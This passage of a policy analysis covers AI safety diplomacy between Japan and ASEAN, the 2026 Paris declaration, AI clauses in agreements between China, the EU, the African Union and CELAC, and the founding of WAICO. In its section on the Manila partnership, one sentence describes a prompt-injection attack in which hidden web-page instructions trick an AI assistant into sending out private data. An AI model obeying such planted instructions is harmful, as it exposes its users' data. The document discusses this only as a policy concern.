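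In Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN's vision for "Co-Creating" AI*, Angeline Tan and Kei Koga trace the diplomatic term "co-creation" to a joint vision statement of December 2023, which marked 50 years of relations between Japan and ASEAN. Japan had long spoken of an equal partnership with Southeast Asia, but for decades it mostly gave aid and the region received it. Several ASEAN members are now rich enough for the exchange to go both ways. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have each built their own language models, so Japan can learn from them too.

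Cambodia signed a memorandum with Japan on the sidelines of the January 2026 meetings on developing a large language model in Khmer. Tan and Koga describe the project as modest but valuable for a country that may lack the resources to build a model alone. They warn that Japan's projects are at an early stage and do not guarantee independence from foreign AI.

A Khmer model is mainly meant to widen access to AI, but it could also help with safety. Building one requires a large collection of Khmer text and people who can judge Khmer answers, and a safety test requires much the same. If Cambodia and Japan kept some of that material for testing, Cambodian officials could use it to check the American and Chinese models that many people will use anyway. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists language models and safety benchmarks in the same paragraph of its plan but does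 not propose connecting them in this way.

Japan also has a research network that could do such work. Its national communications institute runs a "virtual organisation" with 107 institutions in ten ASEAN countries. The network has carried out 52 joint projects in fields such as farming, health and disaster prevention. For 2026 the organisers planned to accept proposals from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have few AI researchers. A multilingual safety test would work well as one of the network's joint projects.

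So far the initiative seems to be moving towards industry. When Japanese officials briefed ASEAN on its progress in October 2026, they promoted "vertical AI", meaning systems for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines.

### The partnership launched in Manila

Takaichi announced the newest part of this cooperation, the Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, at the summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. It aims to find ways to address "emerging AI vulnerabilities", according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). Takaichi said AI's rapid development was creating new weaknesses and that Japan and ASEAN would seek solutions to the pressing ones together.

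"Vulnerabilities" here could mean weaknesses in an AI system itself, or weaknesses in ordinary software that a capable model finds and an attacker then exploits. In the first case, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that trick an AI assistant into sending out private data, and defenders would respond by fixing or restricting the AI system. In the second, they would need to repair other software faster, including the software used in hospital databases and power stations.

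Japan was probably thinking more of the second. In June 2026 its government published a draft revision of its national AI plan that stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks using AI. The drafters had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. G7 digital ministers then discussed "AI security" at an online meeting on 20 October, and their chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI that included the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Eight days before the Manila summit, Takaichi named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges. The partnership could therefore cover loss of control as well, but nothing known about it indicates that it does.

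It is also unclear who will run it and how it will be funded. Neither the English account nor 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), which draws on the summary from the prime minister's office, mentions a responsible agency or a budget. The communications ministry leads on AI with ASEAN's digital ministers. It shares the regular cybersecurity talks with the economy ministry and the national cybersecurity office, so any of the three could plausibly take charge.

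ASEAN's enthusiasm for the new partnership is hard to judge. According to 日本時事新聞, its leaders welcomed Japan's work in many fields and praised several programmes by name, including the Co-Creation Initiative, youth exchanges and scholarships, but did not mention the partnership among them. Although it had only just started and there was nothing to praise yet, the omission suggests that Japan was the side pushing for it.

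The practical work will most likely take place at a cybersecurity training centre that Japan and ASEAN have run since 2018. Japan's current support for the centre ends in February 2027. A new project, provisionally running from June 2027 to May 2031, would keep the centre's cyber exercises and add training on AI security, development and governance. Officials, small companies and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. As of January 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had not settled the cost. Japan planned the project well before the Manila summit, so the partnership may consist mainly of this existing plan under a new name. Even so, training power grid operators to withstand AI-assisted attacks would be more useful than another declaration.

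Japan's known spending in this area is modest. Its communications ministry has paid 2.1 million US dollars into its technology fund with ASEAN since 2009, about a fifth of what China pays into its general cooperation fund every year. This comparison leaves out the ASEAN projects that Japan funds through a separate integration fund and its aid agency. The technology fund alone could not support a serious testing programme.

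### Japan's signature in Paris

On 9 November 2026 the French government hosted an international meeting on AI security, which Japanese prime minister Takaichi joined online. Two days later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that she had called for more AI safety but had not signed the closing document. If true, this would have undermined Japan's new offer to ASEAN.

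The report was wrong, or at least out of date when it appeared. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, lists Japan as one of nine signatory countries. The others are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

An earlier list probably caused the confusion. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, listed only six countries, not including Japan. It stated that the declaration was open to new endorsements and "is being updated". The Dutch list, published the next day, includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch version also changes the text, adding "verification" to the matters on which signatories want quick results.

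Japan was missing from the first list but is on the later one, so it did not refuse the text. It may have needed a few more hours to approve it, or the first list may have been incomplete. Takaichi's remarks also suggest support. She told the meeting that international cooperation was essential and that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

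The declaration is much closer to AI safety in the strict sense than anything Japan has agreed with ASEAN. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from models' growing autonomy, "including loss of control". The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. The companies that signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also promise to have ways to shut down models under their control.

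The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, since a company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the text.

No ASEAN government is on either list. Singapore's absence is the most surprising, given its work on testing, though it may not have been invited or may sign later. Japan could still bring some of the Paris text to ASEAN, starting by sharing test results with the working group in Southeast Asia. The signatories want such results to be more accessible "to countries across different regions".

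### South Korea, India and the European Union

South Korea hosted the AI summit of May 2024, at which leading companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and it has an AI safety institute. But when it raised its relations with ASEAN to a comprehensive strategic partnership in October 2024, the two sides' joint statement treated AI as one part of digital cooperation. South Korea has offered about 30 million US dollars over five years for a joint digital programme, which is more than Japan's technology fund. The programme covers computing power, data and training, all of which ASEAN wants, but not a shared safety test.

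India and ASEAN wrote more about AI in their October 2024 joint statement on digital transformation. They called access to computing power, data and large AI models key to sustainable development, and promised to cooperate on skills. They also welcomed joint studies on standards and tools for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, which is a step towards testing but still some way from using such tools. In July 2026 their foreign ministers described online fraud as a shared security concern that "demands our collective action", firmer language than they had used about AI.

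The European Union has the strictest AI law of any ASEAN partner, including duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but its text with ASEAN is the vaguest of the three. According to ASEAN's record of July 2026, the foreign ministers "looked forward to exploring stronger cooperation" on digital trade, AI and other technologies. They gave innovation, competitiveness and connectivity as reasons and did not mention safety in that passage.

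Europe's AI rules may be part of the problem. ASEAN chose voluntary guides after European officials had argued for binding law, and its members have little reason to reopen that argument in a joint statement. The two sides plan a summit in 2027 for the 50th anniversary of their relations. A proposal to share test methods that does not mention the AI Act would have a better chance there than another attempt to persuade ASEAN to adopt a similar law.

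### How far neutrality explains the difference

Tan and Koga argue that Japan could be "a more neutral partner" for ASEAN, which wants help with AI without depending on American or Chinese technology. The Hanoi statement gives this idea some support, since ASEAN's members accepted a text that includes testing, named their own safety network as a channel for the work and backed Japan's plan. They would probably have been more suspicious of an American or Chinese offer to design the region's safety benchmarks, because the leading models to be tested are American and Chinese.

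But Japan is part of the contest, as an American ally and a member of the Quad. For years it has promoted in Southeast Asia the use of Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with equipment from several suppliers, which makes it easier to avoid relying on one company such as Huawei. In Manila, Takaichi spoke of strengthening supply chains against "arbitrary export restrictions", very likely with China in mind.

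Japan also wants to sell AI in Southeast Asia. About 10,000 Japanese companies operate in ASEAN, and Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* reports that Japan needs to move quickly because American and Chinese investment is growing. The article cites an estimate that Southeast Asia's AI market will be worth 17.2 billion US dollars in 2033, nearly four times its 2024 size. Japan's interest in trustworthy AI is compatible with its commercial aims, since trust is a selling point for a country whose models are not the most capable.

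Distance from Washington and Beijing does not by itself explain why Japan has gone further with ASEAN than the other three partners. On that basis, the European Union should have gone at least as far. South Korea and India have not matched Japan either, though South Korea is an American ally and India also belongs to the Quad. Japan differs from all three in practical ways. It had a code that it wanted others to use, and it negotiated in January 2026, when the work could be tied to ASEAN's new guide and planned network.

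The claim that neutrality helps is weaker still for tests that specialists have run, since the United States took part in the safety institutes' joint tests despite its rivalry with China. Japan's neutrality may have made it easier to include the word "testing" in a text agreed with all of ASEAN. But the working group will need people who can run the tests, and Japan has not yet said how many it will send or pay for.

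## Africa and Latin America in talks with China and the European Union

Outside powers have less to build on in Africa and Latin America than Japan had in Southeast Asia, where it could tie its offer to a working group and a planned safety network that ASEAN had already agreed on. The African Union (AU) has a detailed AI strategy but acknowledges that its own staff need training to carry it out. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) has 33 members and no permanent secretariat. China and the European Union hold summits or ministers' meetings with both regions. Their latest main agreements with Africa contain eight sentences that name AI, only one of which is mainly about its dangers.

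### The African Union's AI strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, which represents all 55 members, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy sets out fifteen areas of action. Four are mainly about rules or risks: governance, the integrity of information, ethics, and technical standards for safety and security. The other eleven are about using AI in public services, farming, health and business; finding the data, skills and money to do so; and working with other countries.

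The part on safety starts by defining AI systems as safe and secure if unauthorised people cannot get into them, no data leaks out, and operators quickly find and contain any breach. This definition covers only computer security, so a chatbot that no hacker could reach would count as safe even if it told a nurse to give the wrong dose.

The AU's list of threats is much broader. It includes cyberattacks, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, illegal surveillance, and fake media that weaken trust in elections. It also includes physical dangers as companies and governments build generative AI into power grids, other critical infrastructure and military systems. The AU credits the list to a British government paper on generative AI, published alongside Britain's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. The AU added its own warning that AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict and lead both sides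 to arm against each other.

In a later passage on global governance, the AU gives its Commission, the bloc's executive, the job of leading Africa's part in debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This wording is more direct than anything in ASEAN's joint statements with the United States and Japan. But it is a single phrase, and the actions listed under it are meant to increase African participation by training diplomats, agreeing on common positions and bidding to host events. The AU complains that most meetings take place in cities in rich countries, which are expensive to travel to, and that many of the African experts who attend are based abroad.

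The strategy does provide for some safety work at home. The AU plans to:

- name a centre of excellence to analyse AI risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure;
- set up an expert group on AI, peace and security, whose subjects would include autonomous weapons;
- hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security;
- commission African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks.

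According to the timetable, the AU should name its centres of excellence in 2025 or 2026, review the strategy in 2027 and start the main projects in 2028. A centre that could test models would give outside powers a partner comparable to Singapore's institute. However, the AU plans for the centres to analyse risks, and does not mention giving them access to models or staff to test them.

The AU wants African governments and companies to pay for most AI development, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities", but it calls current financing from Africa's private sector "insignificant". It promises to raise money for the strategy from members and partners but gives no figure. The AU will therefore probably depend on outsiders for much of the early work.

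The African Union's AI strategy is not binding. Member states are supposed to turn it into national policy, and in mid-2024 only six had a separate AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI. That seems right for the next few years, because many African states already have such laws and officials who apply them. But a data protection office would find it harder to determine whether a model would help someone attack a hospital than to stop a company from misusing medical records.

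### What China and 53 African governments agreed

China deals with Africa mainly through the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation (FOCAC), where the AU has a seat but does not negotiate for its members. The heads of delegation from China and 53 African countries and the chairperson of the AU Commission met in Beijing in September 2024. They adopted a three-year plan by consensus, the *Forum on China-Africa Cooperation Beijing Action Plan (2025-2027)* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Between summits, a Chinese committee consults African ambassadors in Beijing. The Republic of the Congo is the African co-chair until 2027.

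This arrangement favours China, which needs to settle only its own position, while the African side has to consult dozens of governments. ASEAN has only eleven members, one of which coordinates relations with China. More than a year after the summit, the AU was still working to align the plan with Agenda 2063, its long-term development programme. A representative of the AU Commission spoke at consultations on this in Beijing on 2 December 2025, according to the African Union's *Keynote Address* (2025).

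Seven sentences of the plan name AI.

| Clause | Key words on AI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4.3.1 | The African side "welcomes the Global AI Governance Initiative" | Global governance |
| 3.4.3.2, first sentence | "bridge the AI and digital divide, jointly prevent risks" | Global governance |
| 3.4.3.2, second sentence | Opposes "technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures" | Access to technology |
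| 3.4.3.2, third sentence | "cooperate to stem the potential dangers that could arise in AI use" | Safety |
| 3.4.3.3 | "strengthen international cooperation on capacity building of AI" | Skills and data |
| 3.4.3.4 | "exchanges and dialogue on AI, data security and in other areas" | Data |
| 3.5.10 | AI listed between "connectivity" and "industrialization" | Development |

One sentence is mainly about safety, two are mainly about skills or data, and none is mainly about infrastructure. Three sentences mention safety if the count includes the governments' promises to "jointly prevent risks" and to exchange experience on the "legitimate and safe application of new technologies". None of the three names a type of danger, a responsible ministry or a date.

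The plan's one sentence on the dangers of AI may have come from the African side. The text normally uses "the two sides", but this sentence uses "the two parties", as does a passage on an African infrastructure programme. This is weak evidence, since several translators may have worked on the text. If the sentence did come from the African side, some African government wanted the plan to mention the dangers of AI.

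The firmest language is about access. In clause 3.4.3.2, the governments reject "exclusive blocs" and barriers that hold back other countries' AI development, very likely with American export controls on chips in mind. The African side also "welcomes" the governance initiative that China's president, Xi Jinping, announced in 2023. That is warmer than ASEAN's response to China's AI proposals in July 2026, though ASEAN was responding to specific proposals for its summit rather than general principles. Xi's initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control, so the African governments indirectly endorsed one line on loss of control.

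Other parts of the plan contain the promises with numbers. China offered to help Chinese companies carry out 20 digital infrastructure and demonstration projects in Africa, and to work with African governments to train 1,000 digital specialists. The two sides would also cooperate on high-performance computing and robotics. AI systems need all of this, but the digital economy chapter does not mention AI. China promised 360 billion yuan (about 50 billion US dollars) in finance over three years for all kinds of cooperation, with no share set aside for AI.

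The plan does not mention the AU's AI strategy, which AU ministers had adopted seven weeks earlier. Officials may have finished most of the plan's text before the strategy was adopted. By contrast, the American and Japanese statements with ASEAN both cite ASEAN's AI guide, which gives the bloc's officials a basis for follow-up. African officials who want to discuss safety with China have to rely on the words "potential dangers".

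### What China has delivered

China published its own account of progress in June 2025, after a ministers' meeting in Hunan. Item 17 of the 35 in CGTN's *List of the Outcomes of the Implementation of the Follow-up Actions* covers training and other capacity building in AI. China reported that it had proposed a capacity-building plan, founded a "Group of Friends" on the subject with Zambia, held workshops and supported Rwanda in hosting the Global AI Summit on Africa.

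All of these things happened, but the first two are not specific to Africa. The Group of Friends works at the United Nations and is open to countries from every region. According to Fudan University, more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended one of its meetings. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, praised the group's work on digital transformation and capacity building. It is reasonable to count the group as a result for Zambia, but counting it as a result for Africa overstates what the other 52 governments received.

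In 2024 the governments placed most of their AI clauses in the chapter on peace and security, beside cybersecurity. Nine months later, China's list put AI under development cooperation, and item 17 did not mention the exchanges and dialogue on AI or the "potential dangers". Chinese and African officials may have held such exchanges in other settings, since FOCAC has many smaller forums.

Two of these forums deal with digital policy. China's industry ministry hosted 26 African countries in Beijing in July 2024, shortly before the summit. The participants issued an action plan with ten demonstration projects and training for at least 1,000 people (Africanews, *China and 26 African countries agree to strengthen partnerships in digital field*, 2024). Senegal's telecommunications minister, Alioune Sall, looked forward to "innovative infrastructures".

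China's internet regulator has its own forum, which met in Xiamen in September 2025 and included a session on AI development and governance. China used the meeting to announce an action plan for 2025 and 2026 and a network for Chinese internet companies working in Africa, according to the Fujian provincial government (2025). The plan covers communications, e-commerce, cybersecurity, AI and online media, according to Biegon's *China pledges ICT, AI, and cybersecurity boost for Africa's growth*. The plan was a Chinese offer, much like the ethics and safety initiative at the Nanning roundtable a year later. In its opening passage, as quoted in Africa China Press Centre's *China issues action plan on online media AI cybersecurity digital economy*, China "would like to propose" the measures.

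By late 2026, Chinese officials and state media were treating AI in Africa mostly as business. In August, officials from China and the Republic of the Congo met as co-chairs of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, and the Chinese side listed AI, farming, health and green development as areas to develop, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. People's Daily's *Digital trade, AI inject new momentum into China-Africa ties* (2026) describes AI as a new driver of growth in China's trade with Africa, which was worth 348 billion US dollars in 2025.

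The most concrete recent plan is a programme of joint scientific research and technology transfer for 2026 to 2030, which China launched on 11 November 2026 at a meeting in Wuhan with officials from 40 African countries. A Shanghai research institute presented a report there on uses of AI for Africa. According to Yicai, the report covers health, energy, ports and logistics, vocational training, and affordable computing. One proposal is to use image recognition to help small clinics diagnose malaria and tuberculosis. Another is to develop small models that run on cheap devices with a slow internet connection.

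These ideas fit local needs. A clinic without a radiologist gains a lot from a program that can read chest X-rays, and a small model on a local device keeps working when the connection fails. But such a program can miss cases if its developers trained it on X-rays from patients and machines unlike the clinic's. Before relying on it, a health ministry would need to test it on local X-rays and count the missed cases. The joint research programme could pay for these tests, which would be a good way to act on the promise to prevent risks together.

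### The European Union's single clause

The European Union, unlike China, negotiates with the AU as a bloc. Angola's president, João Lourenço, who chaired the AU in 2025, and António Costa, the president of the European Council, led the seventh AU-EU summit in Luanda on 24 and 25 November that year. The 49-paragraph *Joint Declaration* (Council of the European Union, 2025) adopted there mentions AI once, at the end of paragraph 15, where the leaders promise to strengthen regional innovation, including work on "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence that respects intellectual property rights".

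The clause is about innovation, and it specifically protects only patent and copyright owners. "Trustworthy" can include safety, as it does in much of Europe's own policy, but the leaders did not define the word. The same paragraph calls for digital skills and for online safety, "in particular for women and children", without linking either to AI. Counted the same way as the Chinese plan, the declaration has one AI clause, which is not mainly about safety, infrastructure, skills or data.

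Kwinika (2025), in *AI with Integrity, insights from the AU-EU Summit*, listed the pledge on responsible AI first among the summit's results, which gives it a lot of prominence given that it was only part of a sentence. Kwinika also wrote that Africa was expected to benefit most while playing "second fiddle" to Europe.

The leaders welcomed the AU's Digital Transformation Strategy by name but did not name its AI strategy. The AU had adopted the AI strategy sixteen months earlier, so timing does not explain the omission. It had also told its Commission to make AI a key subject in its partnerships. Either the AU's negotiators did not press for a mention or the Europeans preferred the older and broader document.

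Europe has a better way of checking results than China, at least on paper. The leaders gave senior officials six months, until late May 2026, to adopt an implementation plan based on an EU document. They also promised a permanent follow-up mechanism and regular updates of a joint monitoring report. Because both sides write that report, it should be more reliable than a list China compiles about its own promises. But the leaders named no project, institution or sum of money for AI, so the implementation plan would have to add one before anyone could monitor progress on AI.

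### Latin America's forum with China

CELAC is more loosely organized than the AU. Its presidency rotates among the members, and whichever government holds it has to use its own diplomats to prepare the meetings. China and CELAC held their fourth ministers' meeting in Beijing on 13 May 2025. The presidents of Colombia, Brazil and Chile also attended. The meeting adopted a declaration and a joint action plan for 2025 to 2027, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

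Zhou (2025), in *Joint declaration, action plan new milestones for ties*, reports that the two sides plan to carry out more than 100 projects in three years, and that China added 20 measures of its own. In his opening speech, Xi listed AI with clean energy, 5G networks and the digital economy as "emerging areas" of a development programme, according to the text from the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office (2025). Like the AI clause in Luanda, this passage was about growth.

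The Latin American side may have committed itself only weakly to the plan, if at all. In the *Declaración de Beijing de la Cuarta Reunión Ministerial del Foro China-Celac* (2025), published by Colombia's Presidency, the ministers only "consider the possibilities" in the plan and say they are willing to analyse them. Colombia held the CELAC presidency, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs used similarly careful language in *Plan de Acción 2025–2027*, which describes the plan as a roadmap that cooperation "will try to follow". Governments can choose whether to take up any AI clause in such a plan, however it is worded.

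CELAC's divisions probably explain this caution. Its members range from close partners of China to governments that recognise Taiwan and have no official relations with Beijing. In the Chinese text of the plan, even the clause on strengthening the forum refers to members' differing national conditions and positions. CELAC's members seem to have let the text through and kept their freedom to ignore it, whereas a difficult member of ASEAN can delay a text.

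Governments can also work with China on AI directly. Uruguay was next in line for the CELAC presidency when the ministers met in Beijing. In early 2026 it issued a joint declaration with China that lists AI among many possible areas of cooperation, including ports, customs and joint laboratories, according to Uruguay's Presidency. Other governments in both regions went further and signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026.

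Colombia's foreign minister at the time, Laura Sarabia, said of her government's aims for the 2025 meeting that "diversifying markets must become a reality" (Andina, *China and CELAC commit to multilateralism and promote projects through 2027*, 2025). Her ministry's summary of the main commitments begins with investment forums and a seminar on "panda bonds", which foreign borrowers issue in Chinese currency. For a government with these priorities, AI is another industry in which to find a second supplier.

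### The Digital Alliance with Europe

In March 2023 in Bogotá, the EU and governments in Latin America and the Caribbean launched their Digital Alliance, an informal framework for discussing digital policy, including AI, and for finding investment. Its best-known projects are an extension of the BELLA fibre-optic network, which links universities in the two regions, and centres that provide European satellite data. These infrastructure and data projects could help Latin American researchers train or test AI models but do not require them to do either.

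Leaders from the European Union and from Latin America and the Caribbean gave AI little prominence when they met in Santa Marta, Colombia, on 9 November 2025. In the paragraph on priorities for the joint roadmap they were preparing, they listed climate, energy, regional connections, trade and organised crime, but not AI, according to the Council of the European Union. A digital project could fit under regional connections.

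Research ministers had been more specific six weeks earlier, at the first meeting of its kind between the two regions. They agreed to set up working groups on AI in science, on health, and on climate and energy. Governments can choose whether to join, and each group is to write an 18-month action plan, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU and CELAC states adopt declaration on stronger cooperation in R&I* (2025). The AI group might look at using AI to predict crop diseases or analyse telescope images. Scientists from both regions could also use the group to study how models behave in Portuguese, Quechua or Haitian Creole, if someone proposed it.

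### Present harms, access and frontier risks

Safety clauses are scarce partly because many African and Latin American officials have other priorities, as well as because of Chinese and European preferences. The AU starts its account of AI risks with biased data, discrimination against women and vulnerable people, lost jobs and damage to indigenous knowledge. It then asks foreign partners for help with datasets, computing power, skills and research. The phrase about existential risks comes more than fifty pages later.

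One argument for this order of priorities is that disinformation and illegal surveillance are harming people now, while the worst frontier risks are still uncertain. Another is that many Africans lose more from a lack of AI than from its misuse. The AU counts only about half of the continent's people as online, and a diagnostic program is useless in a village without electricity. African governments also have little influence over how American and Chinese companies build their largest models, so a ministry with two or three AI specialists can reasonably have them work on a data protection case it might win.

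African governments also worry that if rich countries decide powerful AI is too dangerous to share, poor countries may lose access to it before they have benefited. They had this kind of exclusion in mind when they joined China in backing a clause against "development barriers". China has its own interest in that clause, but the worry may still be justified.

The reply is that imported systems carry both kinds of risk. A ministry that buys a foreign model to answer citizens' questions also gets the model's biases, its gaps in Hausa or Amharic, and any weaknesses that would let an attacker take over the service. If the same model can find flaws in software, criminals can use it against a bank in Lagos whether or not Nigeria's government has bought it. Countries with few security specialists will take longer to recover. The AU partly accepts this argument, noting that AI risks are "shared globally"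 and listing critical infrastructure among the possible targets.

The two sides disagree mostly about how to use scarce staff and money. Some measures are useful for both. A government that collects reports of AI failures will hear about biased loan decisions as well as cyberattacks, and test questions in Swahili can show whether a model produces insults or dangerous instructions. The priorities conflict over expensive work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests require rare expertise and the developer's cooperation, and would be a poor use of a small country's budget. African and Latin American governments would do better to ask the countries that run such tests to share the results.

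In August 2026 Sierra Leone's information minister, Chernor Abduli Bah, told a media forum in Beijing that his country wanted to be "part of the process of creating AI models" so that they met its needs. At the same forum the head of South Africa's public broadcaster, Nomsa Lebogang Chabeli, praised AI for overcoming language barriers but warned of its dangers in the media. She suggested that China and African countries work together on regulation, according to Xinhua's *AI drives China-Africa media collaboration* (2026). Three months later Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration on frontier AI. It was the only country from Africa or Latin America on the Dutch government's list of signatories.

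Kenya has gone further in practice, as a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose 2025 tests included Kiswahili. Neither Kenya nor Sierra Leone needed the AU's agreement to take these steps, and neither step resulted from the talks with China or the EU. African governments could raise test results with both partners in 2027, when FOCAC's ministers are due to meet in the Republic of the Congo and the AU to review its strategy.

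## The World AI Cooperation Organization: from regional talks to a treaty body

African, Latin American and Southeast Asian governments can now also work with China on AI through a new intergovernmental organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based there. By November it had 38 founding members, at least four of them from ASEAN. The treaty gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than any of the centres China has opened for Southeast Asia. But in November China was still preparing WAICO to start work, and the treaty's known provisions do not require members to do anything specific about AI safety.

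### From proposal to signature in under a year

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). It did so at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade show and meeting of officials in Shanghai. The conference issued a plan for global AI governance the same day. The plan, published in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)* (2025), opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings "unprecedented risk challenges".

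Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 officials in Beijing were stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), so it is hard to tell which governments negotiated the text or what they changed. The text probably began as a Chinese draft, since it was ready for 29 signatures within a year.

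The regional talks prepared the ground for WAICO but did not produce it. Its members are individual states, so China could sign them up one at a time without a bloc's agreement. This mattered in Southeast Asia, where Indonesia and Laos signed on 16 July, but within a week ASEAN's foreign ministers did no more than "note" China's latest AI proposals. The United States also recruits partners individually for Pax Silica, its supply-chain programme, but it chooses them, while China says any country may join WAICO.

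### Who signed

The 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). These add up to 29 only if the twelve Asian countries exclude China. If so, neither the United States nor any member of the European Union signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July.

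| Region | Signed on 16 July | Countries named in reports | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | China | |
| Rest of Asia | 12 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |
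| Total | 29 | 16 | 8 |

That makes 37 countries. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), so another country must have joined with less publicity.

The four ASEAN members known to have signed are Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei. Their signatories differed widely in rank. Laos sent its foreign minister, who is also a deputy prime minister, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brunei's minister of transport and infocommunications signed two weeks later. The diplomat temporarily in charge of Vietnam's Beijing embassy signed for Vietnam. The ambassador may simply have been away, but the choice hardly suggests that Vietnam wanted to draw attention to joining.

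Reports of the signings do not name any of the other seven members: Cambodia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste. Some of them could be among the five unnamed Asian signatories. Cambodia and Myanmar are the most likely, given their close relations with China. Singapore and Malaysia probably did not sign, because Chinese officials would have had good reason to mention them if they had.

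The accounts give no reasons for staying out, though recent policy offers some clues. In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a framework under the United Nations, and the Philippines is due to host a large Pax Silica project. Neither government is known to have linked these choices to WAICO.

WAICO includes at least four of ASEAN's eleven members, 13 of the African Union's 55, and at least four of the 33 in CELAC, the Latin American and Caribbean bloc. Colombia and Uruguay, which dealt with China on AI while leading CELAC or preparing to lead it, did not sign in July. Most governments in each bloc have therefore either decided against joining or not yet decided.

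### Aims, functions and gaps

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a short summary of the agreement on the day of the signing. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

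More detail comes from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, or RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions:

- harmonising technical standards;
- making AI systems from different suppliers work together;
- supporting open-source AI.

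It also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim, which the Chinese summary leaves out. The Russian parliament's newspaper gives the same aim in *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). The wording is so similar that both accounts probably come from one Russian government summary, so they do not count as independent confirmations.

None of these summaries describes WAICO's organs, voting rules, funding or the number of ratifications it needs to enter into force. These details matter more than its aims. If each member has one vote, the African members could easily outvote China. A consensus rule would let any member, from China to Togo, block a decision. If votes depend on contributions, China would almost certainly pay the most and so have the most votes. Funding could give the host similar influence even under equal voting,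 because a secretariat that relies on its host for salaries is unlikely to start a project the host dislikes.

The Russian government seems to think that WAICO cannot bind its members. Russian law requires parliament to ratify any treaty that allows an international organisation to make legally binding decisions for Russia, but the cabinet accepted the WAICO agreement by decree, without a vote in parliament. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the rest of what is known about WAICO's powers.

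The agreement's known content includes little on safety. "Safe" appears among the aims, and the RCC adds the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions". No summary mentions testing models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI goes further, requiring its parties to adopt measures for identifying and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy. WAICO's agreement appears to create an organisation and leave substantive commitments for later.

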